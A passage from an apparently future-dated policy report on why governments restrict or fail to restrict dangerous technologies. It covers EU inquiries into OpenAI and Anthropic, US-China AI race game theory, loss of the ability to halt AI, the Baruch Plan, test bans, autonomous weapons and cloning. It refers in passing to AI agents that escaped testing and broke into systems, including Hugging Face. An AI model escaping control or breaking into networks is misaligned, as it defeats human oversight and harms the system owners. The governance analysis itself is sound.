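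The Commission took a sharper tone on 11 September, when a spokesman said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suspected that some of the industry's warnings about its own products were marketing. But AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

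It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. The Act's text partly supports the Commission, because developers must also assess risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased model best. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU. The companies could also object that the Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before the Commission's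 powers began.

Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It had not yet fined a model developer or restricted a model under its new powers.

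### Why only the EU had a law

Britain's experience is strong evidence that good tests are not enough to produce a law. The government paid for the tests, and the prime minister believed the results. But ministers decided that the danger called for better defences and international talks, and they never published a draft bill on frontier models, so the process stopped at the third and fourth steps in the chain from evidence to law. Veto points don't explain this outcome, because a British government with a large majority can pass almost any bill it wants.

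The institute may have made a law less likely. Ministers could cite its work when asked why they had not legislated. Its access also depended on the goodwill of American companies and, by September, of the White House, which gave ministers a reason not to provoke either. No minister has publicly given this explanation, but it fits the reported delay of February 2025.

The EU did not need strong evidence of danger because its bill was already halfway through the legislative process when ChatGPT drew attention to general-purpose models, opening what Kingdon calls a policy window. The cost also fell mainly on American companies. Governments resisted where European companies stood to lose, as in France and Germany, and those companies' complaints later helped produce the Omnibus.

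Evidence of dangerous capabilities matters more now that the EU has its AI law. The summer's break-ins led to guidance and spending in Britain, but in Brussels they led within three months to questions backed by the threat of fines. To order a model off the market, the Commission would need evidence that could hold up in the EU's courts. It would also need to be willing to confront Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

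## Rivalry between the United States and China

American opponents of AI restrictions most often argue that China would keep developing AI even if the United States restricted it. Sacks used this argument to stop the May executive order. In September 2026, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If a government expects its rival to continue, and so believes its own restraint would not prevent a disaster, even proof that a disaster is likely gives it little reason to hold back.

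### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. A country that races alone gains 40 points and its rival loses 40. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses average out to zero. Any race, whether one country runs it or two, carries a 10% chance of a disaster that hurts both equally. If both hold back, each scores 0. A country's average scores are then:

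| Its choice | Rival's choice | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Hold back | 30 | −60 |
| Hold back | Race | −50 | −140 |
| Race | Race | −10 | −100 |

If a disaster means a loss of 100, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −10, although each would have had 0 if both had held back.

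Suppose new evidence convinces both governments that a disaster would lower each country's score by 1,000. Neither wants to start a race any more, since racing alone scores −60. But if its rival is already racing, a country still does better by joining in (−100) than by holding back (−140). Both will therefore stop if each expects the other to, but will race despite the evidence if each expects the other to race. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. If a disaster lowered scores by 4,000, a 10% chance would be enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result for RAND in 2025: mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

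Evidence of danger can also make winning the race look more valuable. If a test result raises the prize from 40 to 120, a country racing alone gets a payoff of 20 even when a disaster is counted as a loss of 1,000, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. This problem is especially serious for cyber evaluations, because a model that can take over a company's network is also useful to an intelligence service.

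The evidence may even speed up the race if each government thinks the other is more careless. At most one can be right, but both can act on the belief. Suppose each puts the chance of disaster at 5% if it races alone, 15% if only its rival races and 10% if both do. If the evidence raises their estimate of a disaster's harm from 100 points to 1,000, the advantage of joining a rival that is already racing rises from 45 points to 90. If joining also brought a loss of 60 points through spending and public anger, a government that would have stayed out before the evidence would now race. Even without that loss, a government that puts the harm at 1,000 would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that its rival would too. If it thought both sides equally careful, it would need to be only more than 40% sure.

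### Why the cost of disaster can cancel out

Tan models the last stage of a race, when each country must decide whether to deploy an AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. The AI is worth V and costs I to develop. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each country D. The country that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The expected results are:

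- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Going first is better if V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

For example, suppose I is 10, π is 80%, S is zero and D is 100. Going first is better than following once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V passes 37.5. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a rational country deploys at an expected loss. At a V of 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. If a warning shot convinced both countries that D was 1,000, those expected losses would rise to 194 and 200. Going first would still be better by 6, and the upper end of the region would rise to 262.5.

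Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a reason to wait. In the AI race he describes, waiting doesn't protect a country from the other side's mistake. He concludes that a warning shot will do little unless it leads governments to change what each side stands to win or lose.

His result applies only to a rival that will deploy anyway. The same result appears in the two lower rows of the table, where racing is better by 40 points however large the loss from the disaster. His result also depends on three assumptions.

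**The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything.** If the second country got 25% of the value, the point at which going first is worthwhile would rise from 12.5 to 25. At 40% it would rise to 62.5, which is also where a planner who cared about both countries would deploy. With equal shares, neither country would gain by being first. Tan therefore suggests a treaty to share the proceeds. Sharing would slow the race, but it wouldn't make either side more responsive to evidence, because D would still be missing from the formula. The assumption is also doubtful. Patell and Guest (2026) say in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it is not at all clear that sole possession of powerful AI would bring lasting dominance, partly because the leading country would still have to fear retaliation. But leaders who believe in total victory may race for it anyway.

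**The disaster is equally bad for both countries.** If the country that deployed the AI lost an extra 100 points, that extra loss would not cancel out, and the deployment point would rise from 12.5 to 37.5. The risk that runaway agents would wreck the developer's own banks might therefore deter it more than a risk to the whole world. Tan would create such a loss by making developers put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. He admits that nobody could put up enough to match a global catastrophe. The scheme would also need an authority that both Washington and Beijing obeyed.

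**The countries can't make an enforceable agreement.** If they could, they would be able to stop together, and a larger D would be a reason to do so. The delay would help because, in Tan's model, the chance of disaster falls as safety research continues. If a year of research halved the risk from 20% to 10%, a shared year of delay would reduce each country's expected loss by 10 points when D is 100.

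The main difficulty with an agreement to stop is making it believable. Patell and Guest study a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty that restrains a country today may not deter it once AI has made it far stronger, and its next leader may have different intentions. They think partial reassurance could still work if rivals are unsure that AI could give the United States such dominance or that it wants it. Inspections would help with an agreement to stop, but Tan warns that they could also set off a last-minute sprint if they showed the trailing country that its rival was about to win.

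### Leaders who fear for their own lives

Some advocates of restrictions expect leaders to act without waiting for a catastrophe, because an AI that escaped human control might kill them along with everyone else. By contrast, a president who puts off new rules for oil tankers until one runs aground faces little personal risk. These advocates also point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

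In the two-country example, a leader's personal fear has the same effect as increasing the harm assigned to a disaster. With that harm set at 4,000, even a government that thought its rival only slightly likely to stop would hold back. Fear could therefore produce restraint between countries that barely trust each other, but not against a rival that is certain to race, because the leader is in danger either way. The nuclear example also partly supports the opposite view. The American government responded to its early understanding of the bomb by building one, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first, and its 1946 proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. Fear also depends on leaders believing in the danger, and Trump has called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

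### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi and Trump agreed to start government talks on AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Criminals with such a model could attack either country, so both gain from stopping them even while they compete.

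The United States and China went further when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are almost identical. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November". Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

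The summer's break-ins probably contributed to the incident channel. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed ways to communicate about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The talks began before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason for them.

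As of mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an alert would probably follow if an agent got into computer systems in either country without permission. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring frontier developers to do so, though the FRONTIER Act would create one.

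On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The known follow-up is the leaders' third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November. It produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Chinese state media reported that Xi had called more generally for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, which the other accounts don't confirm.

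None of this restricts what a company may train or release, but the rivalry has led to restrictions aimed at the other side. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department limited remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Lutnick's June order against Anthropic had also cited the risk that foreign military intelligence could use the company's models.

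In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's public position goes further than the argument that the United States can't slow down unless China does, since a leader who held only that view should be interested in a limit on both countries. He may doubt that China would keep its word, or he may want faster AI whatever China does. Xi risks little by urging coordination, because China is behind and has less to lose from a slower race, and his reported remarks included no offer to limit Chinese training.

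### What China restricts at home

Chinese developers already need official clearance that no American federal law requires. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. The model must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and meet standards of transparency and reliability (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The rules are conditions on release, the third step of the scale, and do not cover training or in-house use.

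Demonstrated dangerous capabilities almost certainly did not prompt these rules. China adopted them within nine months of ChatGPT's release, well before tests showed that models could do much damage. The assessment is mainly about content, so a model that is good at finding software flaws could still pass it.

The Chinese government has since paid more attention to catastrophic risks from AI. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A non-binding, government-backed safety framework, updated that September, covers AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control. Official emergency guidelines issued the same month sort incidents into four severity levels and recommend automatic monitoring of models' inputs and outputs.

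Chinese institutions have also produced evidence of dangerous capabilities. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute reported tests of 15 models that write code and rated two of them high risk, partly because they could help amateurs produce complete attack programs. China had updated its Cybersecurity Law a month earlier to cover AI risks, so the published report cannot have prompted the change. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks. The American argument that China would not regulate AI is therefore wrong about chatbots, but so far largely right about limits on dangerous capabilities.

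### Losing the ability to stop

Governments that wait for better evidence, or for a rival to move first, may lose the ability to stop AI development. Barnett (2026) makes this argument in *The Closing Window*, starting from a plan in which countries ban training above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. The ban has to come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because a frontier model that may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can then run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

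Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrict AI development. Chips may spread to too many places for governments to track, and developers may learn to train models across many small sites. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take a tenth as many after about two years at the slowest estimated rate, or after less than seven months at the fastest. A threshold like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill would then no longer cover it.

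He rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. The four he considers reversible include the companies' political influence and countries' refusal to accept inspections. A warning shot might change a government's mind about inspections, but it can't make researchers forget an algorithm or bring back model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett doesn't think anyone can identify the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare before they have decided whether to restrict AI. He recommends that they:

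- find out where AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location;
- keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places;
- develop ways to tell whether chips are training a model or running one;
- make developers report their models' abilities and any incidents, and protect whistleblowers;
- begin exchanging information with rivals, for example on the location of large data centres.

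Barnett's employer favours a halt, but these measures would also help a government that wanted only to slow development or enforce safety standards. He describes their costs as relatively small, which is true compared with a halt, but the measures may conflict with one another. Export controls help keep chip manufacturing concentrated for now, but they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and they make the talks harder. Reporting by developers has neither drawback, doesn't require China's agreement, and would give Washington the information it needs to use the incident channel.

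## Weapons bans proposed and not adopted

Barnett's plan for AI, with its monitored sites and mutual inspections, resembles one that the United States proposed for atomic energy in June 1946. American bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki the previous August, so the danger was already clear. Both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons, but they couldn't agree on how, and by 1959 there were more than 10,000 in the world.

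### The Baruch Plan

Most of the plan came from a State Department report that Dean Acheson, David Lilienthal and a group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had finished in March. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from making bombs, since the uranium and many of the plants needed for bombs also have peaceful uses. They wanted an international body to own the mines and run the dangerous plants. It would spread these plants across many countries so that no country would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed.

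President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. Baruch presented his own version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, in a speech that Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security" and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. This arrangement would have made inspection easier, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be in violation, whatever the plant was used for.

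Under Baruch's plan, countries would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating the material for one or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto such penalties, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. He estimated that a country that seized a plant could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be little time for debate.

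The United States would give up its monopoly in stages. It would keep its bombs until the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would learn Soviet secrets before giving up anything comparable, and could then withdraw. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto". Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

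### Gromyko reverses the steps

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that started with disarmament, the last step in Baruch's plan. Countries would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six, according to a news report from that month, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. They would consider how to check compliance only after that, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts, and the Security Council veto would still apply. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to destroy them before anyone could find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

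The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, objected that a ban without inspections would fail as earlier ones had. He said about 30 countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major powers had gone on to develop and stockpile these weapons (*Soviet's Proposal*). The example was a little unfair, since the protocol banned only the weapons' use. But the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which also banned possession and had no inspections, later supported his point. The Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme.

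Gromyko replied in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (*Atomic Energy Control*). The Soviet position softened in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes how a scientific adviser warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but these would work within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

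On 30 December, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Poland had raised ideas for reaching unanimity, but the United States pressed for a vote, according to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Council asked for a second report, and the talks continued into 1948 without result. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

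### Three explanations for the failure

Both plans put the side that had to act first at risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the United States to disarm while the Soviet Union could still hide a bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even a better order of steps might not have solved this, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed so much of the Soviet Union that Soviet leaders would have considered the inspections themselves a threat.

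But if the order of disarmament and inspection had been the main obstacle, both sides would have had a reason to bargain over it, for instance by trading a few bombs for a few inspections. According to the Department of Energy, American officials never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which Acheson and others thought hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others' only real remedy would be the threat of war, whatever the Charter allowed.

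Another explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Stalin may therefore have raced because he expected the United States to race.

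There is also good evidence that the United States was insincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had for the plan, and that both sides kept talking largely for propaganda. The United States was sending its troops home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Many officials also expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet and American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Still, the experts behind the March report seem to have believed their plan could work.

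Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The Soviet bomb programme is the hardest of these causes to dismiss, because it began before the United States had made any offer and so can't be explained by distrust of that offer. But the United States never made an offer generous enough to test whether Stalin would have stopped the programme.

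Hiroshima widened what governments were willing to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the shock of the bomb and the recent war turned a plan that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy. The evidence failed at the third step of the chain, because American and Soviet leaders took it as a reason to have the weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe also think AI would be harder to control in some ways, because its dangers are harder to see, private companies are developing it, and monitoring it would disrupt much more of the economy. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers had more interests in common than in 1946.

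### Banning fallout but not the bomb

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The explosion was equal to about 15 million tons of TNT, roughly two and a half times what the designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's crew died that September. About a month after the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing.

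The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took nine years to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in August 1963. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris crosses a border.

The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspections, because each country could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's borders. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably also made both leaders more eager to reach an agreement.

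The three powers also gave up much less by accepting the ban than they would have by giving up the bomb. They could keep improving their weapons through underground tests, and the United States carried out roughly two thirds of its thousand or so tests after signing. Fallout from atmospheric tests harmed the testing countries' own people. American researchers were finding radioactive strontium in children's milk teeth, which worried parents who had no strong opinion about deterrence. France and China refused to sign because they still wanted to test in the atmosphere.

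Bravo clearly helped cause the treaty, since it started the campaign against testing and the treaty dealt with the harm the test had revealed. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. Similarly, if governments banned testing hacking agents on internet-connected computers, they might prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face without limiting how capable the agents become.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

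An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone switches it on. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Some of these weapons don't use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a person steers them and decides when to fire.

A coalition of civil society groups started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The next year, diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

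The members decide by consensus, so any one of up to 128 countries can block a new protocol at a single stage. If each country had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all 128 would accept it only about 28% of the time. Countries influence one another, but a few large ones can hold out alone.

Members can still agree on a ban by consensus, as they did in 1995 when they prohibited blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. But like the test ban, that protocol let governments keep most of what they wanted. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and armies kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

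Landmines were harder to ban because armies already relied on them. Countries that wanted a ban left the UN process and wrote their own treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could take the same route. Their treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, but it might stigmatize the weapons.

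The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can veto a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4 to request a report on autonomous weapons, and a year later it voted 166 to 3 to call for consultations. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution in one of its committees that called for negotiating an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted countries to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

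Fewer countries support more definite commitments. About 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters report cited in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. WGCU counted at least 50, including France and Germany, calling for a strict timetable. Fifty countries would be more than enough to start a separate treaty, but they could not bind the convention's other members.

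### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules drafted within a year.

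Russia delayed the first day of the UN talks on killer robots by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026). The delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. The expert group has two years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the members chose "develop" instead, the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

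Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. A campaigner called it a "nothing burger". Treaty supporters got a shorter timetable than the United States had offered, and the members agreed for the first time to produce some kind of instrument. But Russia and the United States gave up little, because the consensus rule will still apply in 2028 and either country can then block a binding protocol, whatever the experts recommend.

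### What battlefield use changed

Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures cited by WUWM, and they have killed many civilians in Ukraine and Gaza. Humanitarian organisations and the pope cited such wars when they asked for a treaty. But people controlled most of the drones remotely, so the deaths are better evidence about cheap armed drones than about autonomous weapons. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones that can strike on their own have been used in only a few places so far. Outsiders often can't tell how much a person was involved in an attack. Thirteen years into the campaign, much of the practical case for a ban therefore still depends on forecasts.

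The main moral argument for banning autonomous weapons doesn't depend on battlefield evidence. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told WUWM that it is wrong for an algorithm to make life-and-death decisions and that better technology can't fix this. A general could agree with her on how the weapons perform and still reject her argument, believing that they would hit fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do.

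Support for a treaty has grown as drones have spread. In 2020, Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries in favour of a ban, and by 2026 about 100 countries wanted binding rules. The two counts aren't fully comparable, since binding rules could allow some weapons that a ban would prohibit. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a treaty before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and still do. The wars may have persuaded many countries that don't make these weapons, but not the main producers.

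The war in Ukraine has also made autonomy more useful. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself doesn't need the signal. Since 2025, fear of Russia has also led Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They had no new reason to doubt that mines kill civilians, but they now thought they might need mines to stop an invasion.

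Battlefield use has therefore strengthened both the case for a ban and governments' wish to keep the weapons. Under a consensus rule, the wish to keep them counts for more, because one country can block a ban no matter how many others come to support it.

A narrower ban might have a better chance of adoption. The Red Cross proposes prohibiting only autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restricting the rest. Navies could then presumably keep the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. But anti-personnel drones are among the weapons that armies now at war want most. Checking compliance would also be difficult, since a software update could make some remote-controlled drones autonomous without any visible change.

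### Weapons that states chose not to build

Matthijs Maas argues that states sometimes give up useful weapons, despite the examples of the atomic bomb and autonomous weapons. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. American military weather-control programmes, which dated from the Vietnam War, ended with a treaty.

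Maas thinks people underestimate how common such restraint is, because weapons that nobody built get little attention. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned weapon could never have worked. He considers his own list a low estimate, since governments may have dropped other projects without leaving a public record.

However, many of Maas's cases have little to do with danger. Conflicts of interest among officials ended France's hovertrain, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Maas says that only a few cases of restraint came from genuine concern about risks, treaties, a country's reputation or public pressure. His list also leaves out the technologies that governments did pursue, so it shows that restraint happens but not how often.

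His figures on nuclear weapons are more useful because they include the total number of countries that started or considered a programme, which is between 31 and 38. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so between 71% and 76% stopped or never really began, a much better record than most people expected in the 1950s. Several gave up under American pressure or because the United States had promised to defend them, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by assuring them that their neighbours would hold back too.

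None of the first five countries to build nuclear weapons has given them up. Countries that could rely on a stronger ally often showed restraint, but the leaders did not. This is discouraging for AI, because the United States and China lead its development. Maas doubts that AI will follow the cases where governments did show restraint. Governments found it easier to abandon weapons that took long and uncertain work to develop and earned no money during development, or that a single institution controlled. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, and no single institution could stop them all.

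## Human cloning, gene-edited babies and dangerous virus research

Governments had military reasons to keep atomic bombs and autonomous weapons. Hardly any politician has wanted cloned babies, yet the US Congress tried and failed repeatedly between 1998 and 2007 to ban them. It has done slightly better with gene-edited babies, which it blocks through a clause it must renew every year. Research that makes viruses more dangerous is still legal in most of the world, even after a pandemic that some intelligence agencies think began in a laboratory.

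### The cloning ban that almost everyone wanted

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone who tried to clone a person could expect many miscarriages and perhaps sick children. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, but a private clinic could still attempt it.

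Almost everyone in Congress agreed that nobody should clone a baby. They disagreed about cloned embryos that would never become babies. Scientists hoped to use such embryos to get stem cells that matched a particular patient, but extracting the cells would destroy the embryos. Opponents of abortion saw this as creating human life in order to kill it. A narrow ban would have covered only reproductive cloning, which means using a cloned embryo to start a pregnancy. A wide ban would have covered research cloning too.

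The Senate first considered banning human cloning in 1998, when Republicans introduced a wide ban and Democrats a narrow one. A motion to end debate on the wide ban failed, 42 to 54. The biotechnology industry officially supported the narrow bill but made no effort to pass it once the wide one had failed, according to *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes human genetic engineering. Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of the narrow bill, told his colleagues there was "absolutely no need to act tomorrow", because no reputable scientist wanted to clone a person and nobody yet could.

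By 2001, two scientists and the leader of a religious sect had announced that they were working on cloning people. On 31 July the US House passed a broad ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162. It had first rejected an amendment to allow cloning for research, by 249 to 178, according to *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet*.

The Senate leadership promised a vote the following spring, but by late March 2002 each version seemed to be a few votes short of a majority. *Cloning*, a legislative history by the National Institutes of Health, says that talks on how to hold the vote collapsed on 12 June. Senator Sam Brownback, who sponsored the wide ban, then tried to attach a ban on patents for cloned embryos to a terrorism insurance bill. The Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate on that bill, a step that ruled out unrelated amendments.

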